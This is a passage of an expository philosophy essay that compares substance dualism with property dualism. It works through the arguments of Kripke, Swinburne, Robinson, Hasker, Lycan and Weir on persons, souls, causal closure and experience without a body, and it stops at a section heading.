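Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argues that physicalists who identify people with their bodies have to deny that Descartes could have existed without his. Benjamin Franklin was both the first Postmaster General and the inventor of bifocals, yet there could have been a first Postmaster General even if nobody had invented bifocals. That is possible only because "the inventor of bifocals" is a description, which Franklin might not have satisfied. "Descartes", however, is a name for one particular man, and we can use "B" as a name for his body. If Descartes is B, the two names refer to one thing, which could not have existed without itself.

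Kripke reasons in the same way about a particular pain. If the woman's toothache is identical with a certain state of her brain, and that state could not have existed without a specific arrangement of cells, then neither could the toothache. Yet it seems that she could have had that very toothache without that arrangement, and that the arrangement could have occurred without any ache. A physicalist has to explain away both appearances. The explanation that works for water fails here, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke admits that physicalists may find some other explanation.

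His argument about pain concerns a mental state, not the thing that has it. It also requires only that the ache could have occurred without one specific arrangement of cells, and the ache might still need some brain or other. By itself, the argument supports at most a dualism of states. To show that there is an immaterial substance, one needs the stronger claim that Descartes, or the woman with toothache, could exist with no body at all.

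### Swinburne's version

Even that claim may not be enough. Yablo (1990), in *The real distinction between mind and body*, defends Descartes against several objections but concludes that Descartes shows at best that mind and body are separable, not that they are actually separate. Swinburne agrees that there is a gap. Robinson (2021), in *The Revival of Substance Dualism*, quotes him pointing out that Descartes's essence might be "to have either a body or a soul (or both)", in which case Descartes could exist as a soul without having one now.

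Swinburne (1996), in *Dualism Intact*, tries to close the gap by imagining a person who is already embodied and then loses the body. He first stated the argument in 1984 and keeps that date:

1. I am conscious in 1984.
2. Suppose that I am conscious in 1984 and that something destroys my whole body at the last instant of the year. Whatever else is true in 1984, so long as it is compatible with those two suppositions, it is possible that I still exist in 1985.
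3. It is not possible for me to survive the destruction of my whole body unless I already had a soul in 1984.
4. So my having no soul in 1984 is not compatible with the two suppositions. (If it were, step 2 would allow exactly what step 3 rules out.)
5. What happens to my body at the end of the year makes no difference to whether being conscious beforehand requires a soul. So anyone who is conscious in 1984 has a soul in 1984, and I do.

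The claim about survival in step 3 rests on the general principle that nothing can lose all its parts at once and still exist. An oak may eventually contain none of the sapling's atoms, but only because it replaced them gradually. So if a person survives the sudden loss of all their matter, they must already have had an immaterial part.

Most of Swinburne's critics attack step 2. William Alston and Thomas Smythe suggest that "I am purely material" might be among the other things true in 1984. If that is compatible with being conscious and then losing one's body, step 2 implies that a purely material person could survive the total destruction of their matter, which is absurd. Swinburne replies that it is not compatible, since his argument shows that no conscious person is purely material. He accepts that this will not persuade convinced physicalists, and says he wrote for readers with no firm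 position on mind and body. But such a reader should think they may be purely material, and so has no reason yet to grant step 2.

Swinburne supports the step by imagining a person who loses all control of their body and all feeling in it, but goes on having experiences. He argues that since the body no longer makes any difference to the experiences, they could continue, if only for a second, after its destruction. Robinson objects that a person could lose control of their body and still need its heartbeat and blood flow. Even if a brain produced all of a person's experiences, those experiences might seem to them to have nothing to do with the body.

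### Whether "I" reveals what I am

The most common objection to all these versions is about the word "I". When the woman with toothache thinks "I could exist without my body", she certainly refers to herself. But "I" may refer to her without revealing what sort of thing she is, just as "here" can refer to a place without revealing anything about it. If she is an animal, then she has imagined somebody else, a bodiless being whose mental life is just like hers. According to Swinburne, most materialists accept that such a being is possible and deny only that any actual human being could become one.

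Antoine Arnauld raised an early form of this objection. He argued that Descartes might have been able to conceive of himself without a body only because he did not know his own full nature. Yablo replies that the same objection could be made to anything we conceive. Perhaps Descartes is essentially hairy, and can conceive of himself as bald only because he doesn't know it. Yablo thinks we should trust what we can conceive unless there is some special reason not to. This rule is reasonable, but the two cases are not much alike, because we have independent evidence that people survive going bald and no comparable evidence that they survive losing their bodies.

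Swinburne answers that "I" does reveal what it refers to. He calls it an *informative designator*, a word that nobody can understand without knowing what it is to be the thing it stands for. Such words resemble the transparent concepts that Nida-Rümelin and Goff rely on. A person in pain cannot be wrong about whose pain it is. Swinburne infers that each of us knows what it takes to be the person we are, and that this does not include having a body.

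Two other substance dualists reject this inference. Robinson says that the subject knows who he is, but not fully what he is. Hasker (2021) draws the same distinction in *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?* and adds that a condition may single out a person without including everything essential to that person. In *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?* (2021), Swinburne replies that this is impossible, because conditions that did not entail everything essential to a person would not be enough to make someone that person.

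This seems logically right, but it doesn't establish what Swinburne needs. The woman can be sure that the ache is hers, and being *this* sufferer may be enough to make someone her. But being this sufferer may also entail having a brain, even though she couldn't discover this by reflection, just as people couldn't discover by reflection that the liquid in their wells was H2O. So the objection seems to succeed against arguments that depend on the word "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Weir has constructed a version of the argument that avoids the word. To answer it in the same way, a critic would have to say that our concept of pain also fails to reveal what pain is, which is harder to believe.

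If Descartes's argument works, the mind is a substance by the independence definition, since it could exist without a body, though it might last only for an instant. If Swinburne's version works, the soul is also a single thing that persists through at least one great change, because the same person exists before and after losing the body. He does not claim that the soul would last forever. On his view, the body normally keeps the soul in existence, and something else would have to do so after the body is lost.

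### Survival and degrees

Descartes also argued that the mind is distinct from the body because bodies always have parts and the mind has none. Cutting off a foot, he argued, takes nothing away from the mind. He thought this argument sufficient on its own. His modern successors look for evidence that the mind has no parts in facts about identity. If something has parts, one can imagine replacing more and more of them until it is unclear whether the original thing still exists. If no such unclear cases could arise for persons, that would be a reason to think that persons have no parts.

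The older form of the argument is about survival. Swinburne imagines that a mad surgeon will put the two halves of Alexandra's cerebrum into the skulls of two other people, and then kill whichever of the two she chooses. Each resulting person will be equally continuous with her, both physically and psychologically. Swinburne thinks there must be a truth about whether she survives, but no theory that defines survival by an amount of continuity can supply it. Such a theory would have to explain why, say, 55% is enough but 54% is not. And if both people have enough, they still cannot both be Alexandra, because they are two different people.

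Derek Parfit held that there need not be a definite answer, and that it would not matter. He thought we have reason to care instead about continuity with some later person, which comes in degrees and can hold between one person and two successors. Hasker argues that this attitude is at least coherent. He describes Tubby, a creature shaped like a rugby ball who expects to split across the middle. Tubby knows that neither half will strictly be him, but he regards both as carrying on his life and is not anxious about which half might die. Hasker believes in souls himself, but he thinks Swinburne is offering persuasion rather than argument when he says "surely there is a truth" about Alexandra.

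### The table and Jones

Robinson also doubts that such cases will convince anyone drawn to Parfit's view. After brain surgery, a person with mixed-up memories might well feel only partly like the original. Robinson therefore follows Geoffrey Madell, who in 1981 moved the question from survival to origins.

A wooden table could not have been made of ice, since that would have been a different table. If the carpenter had used wood from another tree for 5% of it, it would presumably have been the same table. But with 25%, there seems to be no hidden fact to discover about whether it would have been the same table. Once we know that the imagined table shares three quarters of its original matter with the real one, we can choose whether to call it the same table.

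Suppose that a sperm with a few molecules changed had fertilised the egg that a man called Jones came from. The resulting body would still have been Jones's if the change was small enough, but not if it was large enough. For some changes in between, as with the table, there is no fact of the matter about whether it would have been the same body. But Jones can also ask whether he himself would have existed.

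He might answer that he would have existed to some degree. Robinson thinks this makes no sense. Suppose that the other man, Jones\*, would have lived a life exactly like Jones's. If Jones is 85% present in that life, which 85% of its experiences are his? It is no better to say that he has all of them, but each only to a degree of 85%. In Madell's words, any state of consciousness "either is or is not mine".

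Jones might instead say that the question has no answer. Robinson replies by imagining that Jones learns he began as one of two twin embryos and that the other died within days. The other could easily have survived instead, and might then have had a life almost exactly like his. Jones could not think that it made no difference to him which of them died. So Robinson concludes that Jones either would or would not have existed in the case of the altered sperm, even if nobody can know which.

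For anything made of parts, some possible origins would leave it unsettled whether that thing would have existed, but no possible origin leaves this unsettled for Jones. So Jones, as a conscious subject, is not made of parts. Bodies and brains are made of parts, so he is neither. He might still be a single indivisible particle of matter, but Robinson finds that idea bizarre.

The appeal to origins does avoid one difficulty, which is that identity can seem like a matter of degree when we imagine someone having lived a very different life. Robinson imagines that his parents had emigrated to China before his birth and that he had grown up there under Mao. That boy would obviously have been him, yet he cannot imagine living the boy's life. Jones\* can be as similar to Jones as we like, so this difficulty does not affect our judgement about him.

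Zimmerman (2020) also believes that persons are immaterial, and has his own argument from the vagueness of physical objects, but he judges that materialists can reasonably resist Robinson's. They can, for example, deny that the story about twins supports the general claim. If the carpenter had used none of the same wood, the result would definitely have been a different table, but that doesn't settle the case of 25%. Similarly, there may be a plain fact about which twin lived, but none about whether Jones would have existed if a few molecules in the sperm had been different. A critic who says this need not hold that Jones would have been 85% present, only that "Jones would have existed" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

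A physicalist could also agree that Jones either would or would not have existed, and say the same about his body. There would then be an exact point at which changing the sperm produces a different body, though nobody could find it. Robinson rules this out because it would give each physical object a "thisness", a basic fact about which object it is that does not depend on its matter or arrangement. But Swinburne, who endorses Robinson's argument, holds that souls have a thisness, and it is not obvious why souls may have one if bodies may not. Robinson mentions another possible reply, David Lewis's theory that claims about what Jones might have been are really about other people who resemble him, but he regards having to accept this theory as a serious disadvantage.

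A more basic doubt is whether Jones's conviction is evidence about what he is made of. Imagining an experience from the inside means imagining having it, and there seems to be no way to imagine half having it. That would be equally true if Jones were a wholly physical animal who could think about himself. Since he would have the same conviction either way, it gives little support to the view that he is immaterial.

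Even if the argument succeeds, it gives half of what the persistence definition requires. The subject would be a single thing without parts, but a claim about how Jones might have begun does not show that he lasts from one day to the next or that he could exist without a body. Robinson concedes that this sort of argument can seem to leave the soul contributing only a bare identity, while the brain accounts for a person's character and intelligence.

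### Hume's bundle

All the arguments so far assume that "I" refers to something. Hume looked for it and reported, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception". He found perceptions of heat, cold, love, hatred and so on, but nothing that had them. According to the bundle theory that philosophers draw from this passage, a mind is a collection of experiences with no further owner.

In *Substance Dualism Fortified*, Nathan (2011) disputes Hume's observation that we find only perceptions when we look inward. Suppose you seem to see a scarlet poppy and recall the experience a moment later. You remember the poppy, but you may also seem to remember something *to which* it appeared. Even if Hume is right that we never find this subject without a perception, it doesn't follow that we find only the perception. John Foster similarly held that we are aware of ourselves *in* having experiences.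 Swinburne adds that a person in pain could have had a different sensation at that moment and still been the same person, so the person and the pain must be distinct.

People who look inwards report different things, and it is hard to see how to settle the disagreement. Even if Nathan is right, what he notices might be a brain. He explicitly leaves aside why the subject should not be physical.

Lowe has an argument that does not depend on introspection. He regards mental states as *modes* of a person, or particular ways that the person is. If two people have exactly similar toothaches at the same time, the natural explanation for there being two aches and not one is that each belongs to a different person. If we can identify an experience only by way of its owner, as Lowe argues, then owners cannot just be collections of experiences, because we would have to identify the experiences before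 we could identify their owner.

A bundle theorist can reply that each ache belongs to a different collection. Hers occurs with a memory of her breakfast, and his with a worry about the bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that an experience's identity might depend on the collection it belongs to, without depending on a separate owner. Hume could not have given this reply, since he thought that perceptions could exist separately. Most philosophers find the idea of a pain that exists outside any collection absurd, but a bundle theorist does not have to accept that idea. However, if an experience's identity depends on its collection, it is less clear that experiences are basic and that the mind is merely built from them.

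### The unity of consciousness

The woman in the dentist's chair sees the lamp, hears the drill and feels the ache together, as parts of one experience. Philosophers call this the unity of consciousness.

In *The Emergent Self* (1999) and a chapter of *The Waning of Materialism*, edited by Koons and Bealer (2010), Hasker argues from this unity that the subject of experience is immaterial. A brain is a system of parts, and whatever it does consists in what those parts do. Suppose one part registers the lamp, another the drill and a third the ache. Then no part is aware of all three, and three separate awarenesses do not add up to one awareness of everything. Similarly, if ten people each see a tenth of a painting, nobody has seen the whole painting. So whatever has the woman's whole experience must function as a single thing rather than as a system of parts, and therefore cannot be her brain.

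Physicalists will answer that the brain as a whole is aware of the lamp, the drill and the ache because its parts are connected in the right way, unlike the ten people in the example. Hasker's argument does challenge them to explain how connections between cells could make up one experience. It has less force against property dualists, who already think that experience is something beyond the physical. They can say that a basic law of nature links the activity of a whole brain to one unified experience. Robinson objects that a brain could sustain such an experience, but that it makes no sense to say the brain has it. Swinburne, who also believes in souls, says that Robinson's claim is "not obvious".

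Bundle theorists such as Parfit and Barry Dainton answer that experiences belong to one mind because they are *co-conscious*, meaning that they occur together in awareness. The ache and the sound of the drill are co-conscious with each other, but not with anything the dentist feels. A. J. Ayer once proposed instead that experiences belong to one mind because they depend on the same brain. Foster objected that the same brain could cause two experiences that are not experienced together, and Ayer accepted the point.

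We seem to notice co-consciousness, which is an advantage of appealing to it, although Hume denied that the mind ever perceives a real connection between its perceptions. The relation fits sights, sounds and pains best. It is less natural to think of deciding to keep still, or attending to the ache, as another item alongside these, since deciding and attending seem to be things that somebody does. Bundle theorists also cannot say what makes experiences co-conscious, and have to treat the relation as basic.

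But it is not clear that substance dualists can explain unified experience any better. If the soul is made of some special stuff, why that stuff has unified experiences is as puzzling as why a brain does. Foster declined to say what the soul is made of, and thought the demand for an answer came from treating the soul too much like a physical object. He may be right, but then the unity of the soul is as basic as co-consciousness, and the dualist has explained the woman's unified experience no further than the bundle theorist has.

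The arguments against the bundle theory support different conclusions about substance. If Lowe is right, experiences belong to something more than a collection of experiences, but that thing need not be immaterial. If Hasker is right, it is immaterial, or at least not a system of physical parts. Neither argument shows that it could exist without a body. Nor does the unity of experience at one moment show that the same subject is there the next. William James thought that each moment has its own "pulse of thought", which takes over the memories of the one before and counts them as its own. If each pulse were a subject, every experience would have a single owner, but no owner would last long enough to be a substance by the persistence definition.

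## Which objections count against both dualisms and which against one

The arguments for both kinds of dualism are inconclusive, so it matters how the two compare as theories. Most philosophers think that substance dualism faces far worse objections. Lycan (2012), in *Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?*, disagrees. He takes nine standard objections to substance dualism and asks how many of them property dualists escape. (He assumes for the sake of discussion that no argument for property dualism is sound, since a sound one would settle the matter whatever the objections.)

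Substance dualism implies property dualism, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Lycan is really comparing substance dualism with property dualism combined with substance physicalism.

| Objection to substance dualism | The complaint | Lycan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Superfluity | Nothing publicly known needs a soul to explain it | Slightly favours property dualism |
| Dependence on the brain | Brain damage impairs reasoning and feeling, not only sensation and movement | Slightly favours property dualism |
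| Pairing | Nothing links one soul to one body | Slightly favours property dualism |
| Evolution | Natural selection could not have produced souls | Slightly favours property dualism |
| Interaction | Immaterial things could not affect physical ones | No difference |
| Lack of location | Souls would exist without being anywhere | No difference |
| Laws of physics | Souls would violate conservation laws and have no place in modern physics' spacetime | No difference |
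| Other minds | Nobody could know what anyone else was thinking | No difference |
| Unity and individuation | Nothing makes a thought belong to one soul and not to another just like it | No difference |

### Causal closure

Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes asking how an immaterial mind could move a body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that the simplest form of this worry assumes that all causes work by impact, as billiard balls do. If causation is only one kind of event regularly following another, there is no reason to rule out immaterial causes in advance.

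A stronger objection appeals to what science has found about physical causes:

1. Some mental events have physical effects. The woman's toothache makes her hand go to her jaw.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. When people act on their feelings, their movements do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death would if two assassins fired fatal shots at once.
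4. So the toothache is itself physical.

Step 2 is the principle of causal closure. It needs some adjustment if quantum events happen by chance, because they would then have no sufficient cause. The usual adjustment, according to *Varieties of Causal Closure*, is to count a cause as sufficient if it determines the probabilities of its possible effects.

The argument does not depend on what has the toothache. If the firing of her nerve cells is enough to move her hand, the pain plays no further part in moving it, whether the pain belongs to her brain, as the property dualist thinks, or to a soul. A property dualist could propose basic laws by which experiences affect the body, but Lycan points out that such laws could just as well link bodies to the properties of souls. He seems right that the objection does not favour either dualism, since both can make the same replies, and every reply has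 drawbacks.

One option is to accept that the hand's movement has two sufficient causes. The obvious objection is that the ache then adds nothing to what the nerve cells already do. Eugene Mills, who defends this option, replies that a sufficient cause need not account for every feature of its effect. A rock may be enough to break a window, but it is the third window broken in the house this year only because two others broke earlier. However, being the third is a fact about how one breakage relates to others. The ache was supposed to help make the hand move, and the nerve cells already account for that.

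Lowe suggested that the mental cause comes between two physical events. A brain event produces the ache, which at the same instant produces the next physical event, and an observer sees only what physics would predict. Every ache would then have exactly the effect that its physical cause should have had by itself, which looks like an absurd coincidence. Lowe questioned whether it makes sense to call basic causal laws coincidental. Even if he is right, his theory is more complicated than one on which the ache does nothing, without explaining any more.

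Epiphenomenalists accept that simpler theory and reject step 1. On their view, brain events cause experiences, but experiences have no physical effects. This keeps physics intact but implies that the woman's hand would have gone to her jaw even if her tooth had not hurt. William James objected that experiences with no effects would have had no reason to evolve. Jackson replied in 1982 that evolution produces plenty of useless by-products. The weight of a polar bear's coat, for example, is a drawback, but the coat could not be warm without it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the features that make a coat warm also explain why it is heavy, whereas nothing in the physics of a useful brain state explains why it should come with a feeling.

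Epiphenomenalism also makes it harder to know that other people have minds. The woman might reason that pain makes her wince, that the man in the next chair is wincing, and that he is therefore probably in pain. But if her pain does not make her wince, she has no reason to use pain to explain his behaviour. A substance dualist who thinks souls move bodies can still reason this way, and so does better here than an epiphenomenalist property dualist.

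A substance dualist can also be an epiphenomenalist. In the Indian Samkhya and Yoga traditions, the soul is pure awareness and has no effect on nature. But most Western substance dualists have wanted the soul to act, so they have to deny closure. Cucu denies it in *Turning the Tables* and knows of no contemporary property dualist who does. So the closure argument threatens both views equally, but their defenders tend to accept different consequences in answering it.

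### Energy, and what happens in the brain

Denying closure means holding that some physical events in the brain lack a sufficient physical cause. Since Leibniz, critics have objected that this would violate the conservation of energy and momentum. They argue that if a mind could move matter, energy would appear in the brain from nowhere. Dennett reports that many people regard this as the "inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, notes that the objection applies equally to any property dualism on which experiences affect the brain.

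Pitts thinks the objection begs the question, because conservation laws are conditional. Physicists describe a system of particles by a quantity called the Lagrangian, *L*, which in simple cases is the energy of motion minus the potential energy. The system's total energy *E* changes over time *t* according to

d*E*/d*t* = −∂*L*/∂*t*

If *L* does not itself change with time, the right-hand side is zero and energy is conserved. When something outside the system pushes on it at some times and not at others, *L* changes, and energy need not be conserved. Engineers routinely deal with such systems. A mind that acted on a brain would be an outside influence of this sort, so the equation gives no reason to expect conservation there. Insisting that energy is conserved in the brain assumes that no mind acts on it, which is what the objection was meant to prove.

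This reply commits dualists to real violations of energy conservation. C. D. Broad hoped to avoid them by suggesting that the mind only redistributes energy and leaves the total unchanged. But conservation holds locally, meaning that the energy in a region can change only if energy flows across its boundary. A mind that made energy vanish at one point and appear at another would violate conservation at both. Because conservation is local, it could also fail in a few brain cells and still hold everywhere else, so there is little reason to fear, as Mario Bunge did, that physics and chemistry would collapse if dualism were true.

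General relativity may be a greater difficulty. Pitts argues that it makes matters worse for dualists, although some have welcomed the theory because many physicists doubt that it conserves energy. In the simplest case, where the mind's influence is a single number at each point in space and time, the equations require that number to be the same everywhere and always. No human mind acts on the whole universe equally, so its influence would have to be zero. Pitts leaves open whether this case is representative.

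The remaining objection rests on evidence from the brain. Barbara Montero and David Papineau hold that by the middle of the twentieth century physiologists had established that all physical effects have physical causes, "even in bodies and brains". The neuroscientist Peter Clarke thought the only substance dualism still remotely defensible was one on which the soul acts only in very particular matters, such as free will. In 1999 D. L. Wilson considered several ways a mind might make a nerve cell fire, such as opening the channels in its membrane, and calculated that each would need a disturbance significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. This is a problem for dualists who hope that minds act within the limits of quantum chance, but it does not show that the larger disturbances never happen.

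Cucu argues that neuroscience supports dualism. When people move without any external cue, activity rises first in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, and then in a series of areas in the frontal cortex, before signals pass down the spinal cord to the muscles. Cucu knows of no research that explains what makes the first cells in this sequence fire faster, so he considers possible causes himself. Hormones seem too slow, for example, and unusually energetic molecules probably do not strike the cells often enough. He finds no plausible mechanism that conserves energy and concludes that the evidence points to a non-physical mind. He adds that his argument does not depend on whether that mind is a substance or a set of properties.

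He can fairly say that nobody has traced every physical cause of a voluntary movement, but his inference to a non-physical cause is much weaker. It relies on a list of candidate causes that he drew up without research to draw on, and it assumes that there is a first cell whose firing needs explaining, although brain cells constantly stimulate one another. He also doubts that the brain contains cells that fire rhythmically without outside stimulation. This looks like a mistake, since physiologists have described such cells in the circuits that control breathing. Physiologists have not strictly proved closure, but they also have not found an event in the brain that clearly needs a mind to explain it.

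### Which soul moves which body

Jaegwon Kim asks what links a particular soul to a particular body. If two people fire guns at the same moment and one victim dies, the positions of the guns and the victim determine which shot was the cause. Suppose that two souls, X and Y, make the same decision at the same moment, and an arm goes up. If souls have no location, it is hard to say what could make X's decision the cause rather than Y's. Answering that the arm belongs to X's body would be circular. As Biola University's *why does my soul act on my particular body* explains, a body is supposed to be X's *because* X acts on it.

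Some philosophers reply that causal relations need no further explanation, and that similar puzzles arise between purely physical things. John Foster proposed laws of nature restricted to particular people, so that one law would link Smith's brain to Smith's mind and to no other mind. Lycan prefers to give souls a location, as Newton did. A soul could occupy roughly the same space as a person's brain and still be immaterial, since it would have no mass or charge and would not be made of atoms. He points out that people have no trouble understanding stories in which ghosts move through space.

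Placing souls in space would also answer the complaint that they are nowhere, and Lycan uses it to explain what makes one soul distinct from another exactly like it. But *Consciousness and the Prospects for Substance Dualism* (Spackman, 2013) sets out Kim's objections to this too. Something would have to explain why a soul is where it is, and it would be circular to say that the soul is there because it acts on the body there. If two souls could be in the same place, location would also fail to pair souls with bodies. If they could not, souls would begin to look like a special sort of material thing. Stewart Goetz and Charles Taliaferro answer that a soul's location may simply be a basic fact. They also allow that souls might share a place, since people could know that a soul and a body are paired without being able to explain why.

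Property dualists avoid most of this. Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, observes that a law linking brain states to experiences can say that whatever has a certain brain state also has a certain experience. To state the same law for souls, a substance dualist first needs a "tethering" relation between each soul and its body. Lycan therefore seems to underrate property dualism's advantage when he calls it slight, at least if the souls in question have no location.

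### Brain damage

In 1984 Paul Churchland argued that the effects of brain damage come close to refuting substance dualism. Brain damage can impair reasoning, emotion and consciousness, but it should leave them largely intact if an immaterial mind did the reasoning and feeling and used the brain only to receive sensations and carry out decisions. Churchland added that this argument does not count against property dualism, because property dualists, like materialists, regard the brain as the seat of all mental activity.

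Lycan replies that no substance dualist has to give the brain such a small role. Descartes knew that the mind depends on the brain in detail. A soul might need a brain to reason, much as most people need a calculator or a pencil for complicated sums. Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, makes a similar point using the example of a man who can pick up some iron filings only with a magnet. Studying the magnet would reveal what he depends on to pick them up, but very little about his own nature.

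These comparisons work better for particular abilities than for consciousness as a whole. A man who loses his magnet cannot pick up the filings, but he is still conscious and still wants them. Hasker, though he believes in souls, asks why a blow to the head or a dose of medicine should interrupt consciousness itself. He concludes that the soul arises from the brain and depends on it for all its activity. Both this soul and Lycan's, which also needs a brain for everything it does, fit the evidence. But the idea of a soul gives no reason to expect such complete dependence, whereas we would expect it if the brain has the experiences. So brain damage does not refute substance dualism, but it seems to favour property dualism more than Lycan allows.

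He thinks the remaining difference is over whether a mind could exist without a body, and he doubts that substance dualists have to accept even that possibility. They do if they think the mind is a substance by the independence definition, but not if they think it is one only by the persistence definition.

### Two objections to property dualism alone

Property dualists face a puzzle about how brains came to have immaterial properties. A brain consists entirely of physical parts, yet on their view the hurtfulness of a pain, unlike the liquidity of water, is more than any arrangement of those parts. Philosophers call this *strong emergence*, and many count it heavily against any theory that implies it. The Chinese Buddhist monk Guifeng Zongmi, who died in 841, raised the same worry. He held that heaven and earth consist of a vital stuff that lacks awareness, and asked how "awareness" could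 "suddenly arise" in humans if they consist only of that stuff.

Property dualists can appeal to Chalmers's view that experience is basic in the way electric charge is. Churchland objects that charge occurs everywhere, down to the smallest particles, while experience seems to occur only in large and highly organised systems. A property dualist could say that the smallest particles also have experience, or something like it, but that is panpsychism. Lycan argues that substance dualists avoid the problem because a soul has no physical parts, so its experience is not a property of a whole that the parts and their arrangement fail to explain.

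This advantage is smaller if the soul comes from the brain. Hasker holds that a complex enough brain produces a new immaterial thing, which seems at least as surprising as a new property. Lycan accepts that the origin of souls is puzzling, but says it does not strike people as impossible in the way strong emergence does. He adds that substance dualists need not believe souls emerge, since God might create them separately. That would remove the puzzle about emergence but rely on a much more controversial claim.

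Schaffer describes a related difficulty that affects both views. The basic laws of physics concern simple things such as particles and fields. A law stating which brain activity goes with pain would have to mention nerve cells, which are far too complicated for a basic law, or else list every arrangement of particles that could make up the activity. J. J. C. Smart complained in 1959 that such laws would be "like nothing so far known in science". Schaffer directs the objection mainly at property dualists, but it also applies to substance dualists who think that brain activity gives rise to experiences in a soul, because their laws would have to describe that activity too.

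Lycan's other objection concerns self-knowledge. The woman knows that her tooth hurts. If she is a soul, the ache is a state of her, or something directly present to her. If she is an animal with a physical brain, it is less clear how that brain could be aware of an immaterial property. Lycan suggests that a property dualist could treat beliefs as ordinary brain states and introspection as a kind of inner perception, in which the ache causes a belief about itself. An epiphenomenalist cannot say this, since the ache would then have a physical effect. But substance dualism may not explain self-knowledge any better, since saying that an experience is directly present to a soul hardly explains how the soul knows about it. Lycan himself is sure only that the objection from emergence is serious.

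### Adding up the scores

Lycan thinks these two objections outweigh the four slight advantages of property dualism, but he decides to be "magnanimous" and concludes that property dualism is "perhaps a little better off".

Even that may favor substance dualism too much, because some of his verdicts depend on others. He counts the problems of other minds and of telling souls apart equally against both dualisms, but he assumes that someone has solved the problem of how mind and body interact. If nobody has, a property dualist can still tell experiences apart by the brains that have them, while a substance dualist can no longer use the proposed way of telling souls apart.

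Lycan gives little weight to the simplicity objection that souls are superfluous, because dualists do not usually introduce souls to explain anything. They believe in souls because of philosophical arguments or, as Moreland says, because they take themselves to be directly aware of a soul. Spackman replies that a theory of the mind still has to explain how experience fits into the world, whatever first led people to accept the theory. Dualists who think the soul can survive the body tend to treat its location, its power to move a body and its link with one particular body as unexplained basic facts. A property dualist needs basic laws too, but does not need a separate thing to have the experiences or a relation to tie that thing to a brain.

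## Whether property dualism leads to substance dualism

Substance dualism implies property dualism, and several philosophers argue that property dualism also implies substance dualism. Property dualism is usually combined with substance physicalism, but these philosophers think that property dualists have to give up substance physicalism.

### Experience without anything physical

Weir asks why defenders of the zombie argument infer that there are non-physical properties but no non-physical substances. When they give a reason, they usually say that an immaterial substance could not interact with a body, but Chalmers and Kim both acknowledge that property dualism has the same difficulty.

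The size of a desk fails Descartes's test for a substance because it could not exist without the rest of the desk, which Weir calls its *metaphysical complement*. One thing is a complement of another if the second could not exist without the first or some replacement for it. Property dualists can say that a toothache is incomplete in the same way, but its complement might be immaterial too. If the ache needed only other experiences, or a non-physical subject, the ache and its complement could exist together without any matter, and together they would be an immaterial substance. To rule this out, property dualists must say that experiences always need something *physical*.

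Weir argues that they cannot say this, given how they argued against physicalism. His reasoning runs:

1. The facts about experience do not entail a priori that anything physical exists.
2. If they do not entail it a priori, they do not necessitate it.
3. So our experiences, together with whatever else they need, could exist without anything physical.
4. So there is something non-physical that can exist by itself, which makes it a substance by Descartes's definition.

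Weir supports step 1 by asking us to conceive of a "ghost world", which has all the experiences that our world has and nothing physical. It seems no harder to conceive of than a zombie world. Besides, if experience entailed that physical things exist, we could refute Berkeley's idealism just by thinking, but nobody has produced a refutation that most philosophers accept. The usual attempts rely on the claim that some perceptions guarantee the existence of what we perceive. Even if one of them worked, the woman in the dentist's chair could use it only to prove that the lamp she is looking at exists, not that her experience needs a brain.

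Property dualists themselves use the principle in step 2 to argue from the conceivability of zombies to their possibility. If their concepts of pain and of matter rule out any hidden fact that would make zombies impossible, those concepts also seem to rule out any that would make experience without a body impossible.

Chalmers rejects similar arguments by Descartes and Kripke. His objection to Descartes concerns the word "I", which Weir's argument does not use. His objection to Kripke is that we have no reliable intuitions about what counts as "that very thing" in another possible world, so the woman may be imagining a bodiless ache that is exactly like hers but not hers. Weir replies that one could say the same about zombies, since we may be conceiving only of physical things that we cannot tell apart from the actual ones.

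The two cases do not seem quite parallel. In the zombie argument, particles exactly like the woman's but without any experience would be enough to show that the physical nature of things does not guarantee consciousness. They need not be the same particles. But if the bodiless ache is exactly like hers and not the same ache, it shows that there could have been immaterial substances, not that she is or has one.

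Moran finds a gap of this kind in Weir's 2024 book. Moran agrees that property dualists must accept that ghost worlds are possible, and imagines one with a single inhabitant, who has all of your experiences and no physical properties. Since this ghost exists alone, it is an immaterial substance. To reach a conclusion about the actual world, Weir relies on the principle that exact duplicates do not differ in what is possible for them. If your experiences make up a thing exactly like the ghost, that thing could also exist alone. But property dualists will deny that your experiences make up a thing. They think there is only one object, a person or a brain, with both mental and physical properties. So Moran thinks Weir needs the further principle that if certain properties make up a substance in one possible world, they must make up something wherever they occur together.

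This further principle is not obviously true. Suppose another possible world contains only an electrically neutral ball, and our world contains a ball that differs only in being charged. The principle seems to imply that our ball includes a second thing, made up of everything about it except its charge. It is more natural to say that there is one ball, which is charged. Weir could reply that zero is also a charge, so no ball is complete without one.

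In a review of the book, Cucu describes another of its arguments, which starts from a principle of symmetry: if one thing is complete without another, the other is complete without it. A cat could exist without its tail, and the tail could exist without the cat. A smile could not exist without the cat, but a cat that stops smiling must have some other expression instead. Property dualists think that a brain could lack experience, with nothing in its place, which makes experience look more like a tail than a smile. They can reply that being unconscious is like having no charge. It is hard to say which comparison is better, so the symmetry argument counts somewhat against property dualism but does not refute it.

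On Weir's account, the only way to avoid the conclusion is to reject step 1. If the inner nature of matter is mental, or makes up mentality, then the facts about experience do entail the existence of something physical, because experiences either are that inner nature or consist of it. But this is panpsychism, so it does not help someone who thinks that brains are ordinary physical things with some extra properties. Weir also describes a variant he calls "transcendent panpsychism", on which the inner nature of matter is not experience but something that experience requires, such as being a subject. He sees little to recommend it, because it makes all matter mental without explaining where consciousness comes from.

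He also concedes that selves do not appear in his argument, so a follower of Hume who believed in experiences that belong to nobody could accept its conclusion and still deny that there are souls.

### Whether a thing with irreducible experiences is physical

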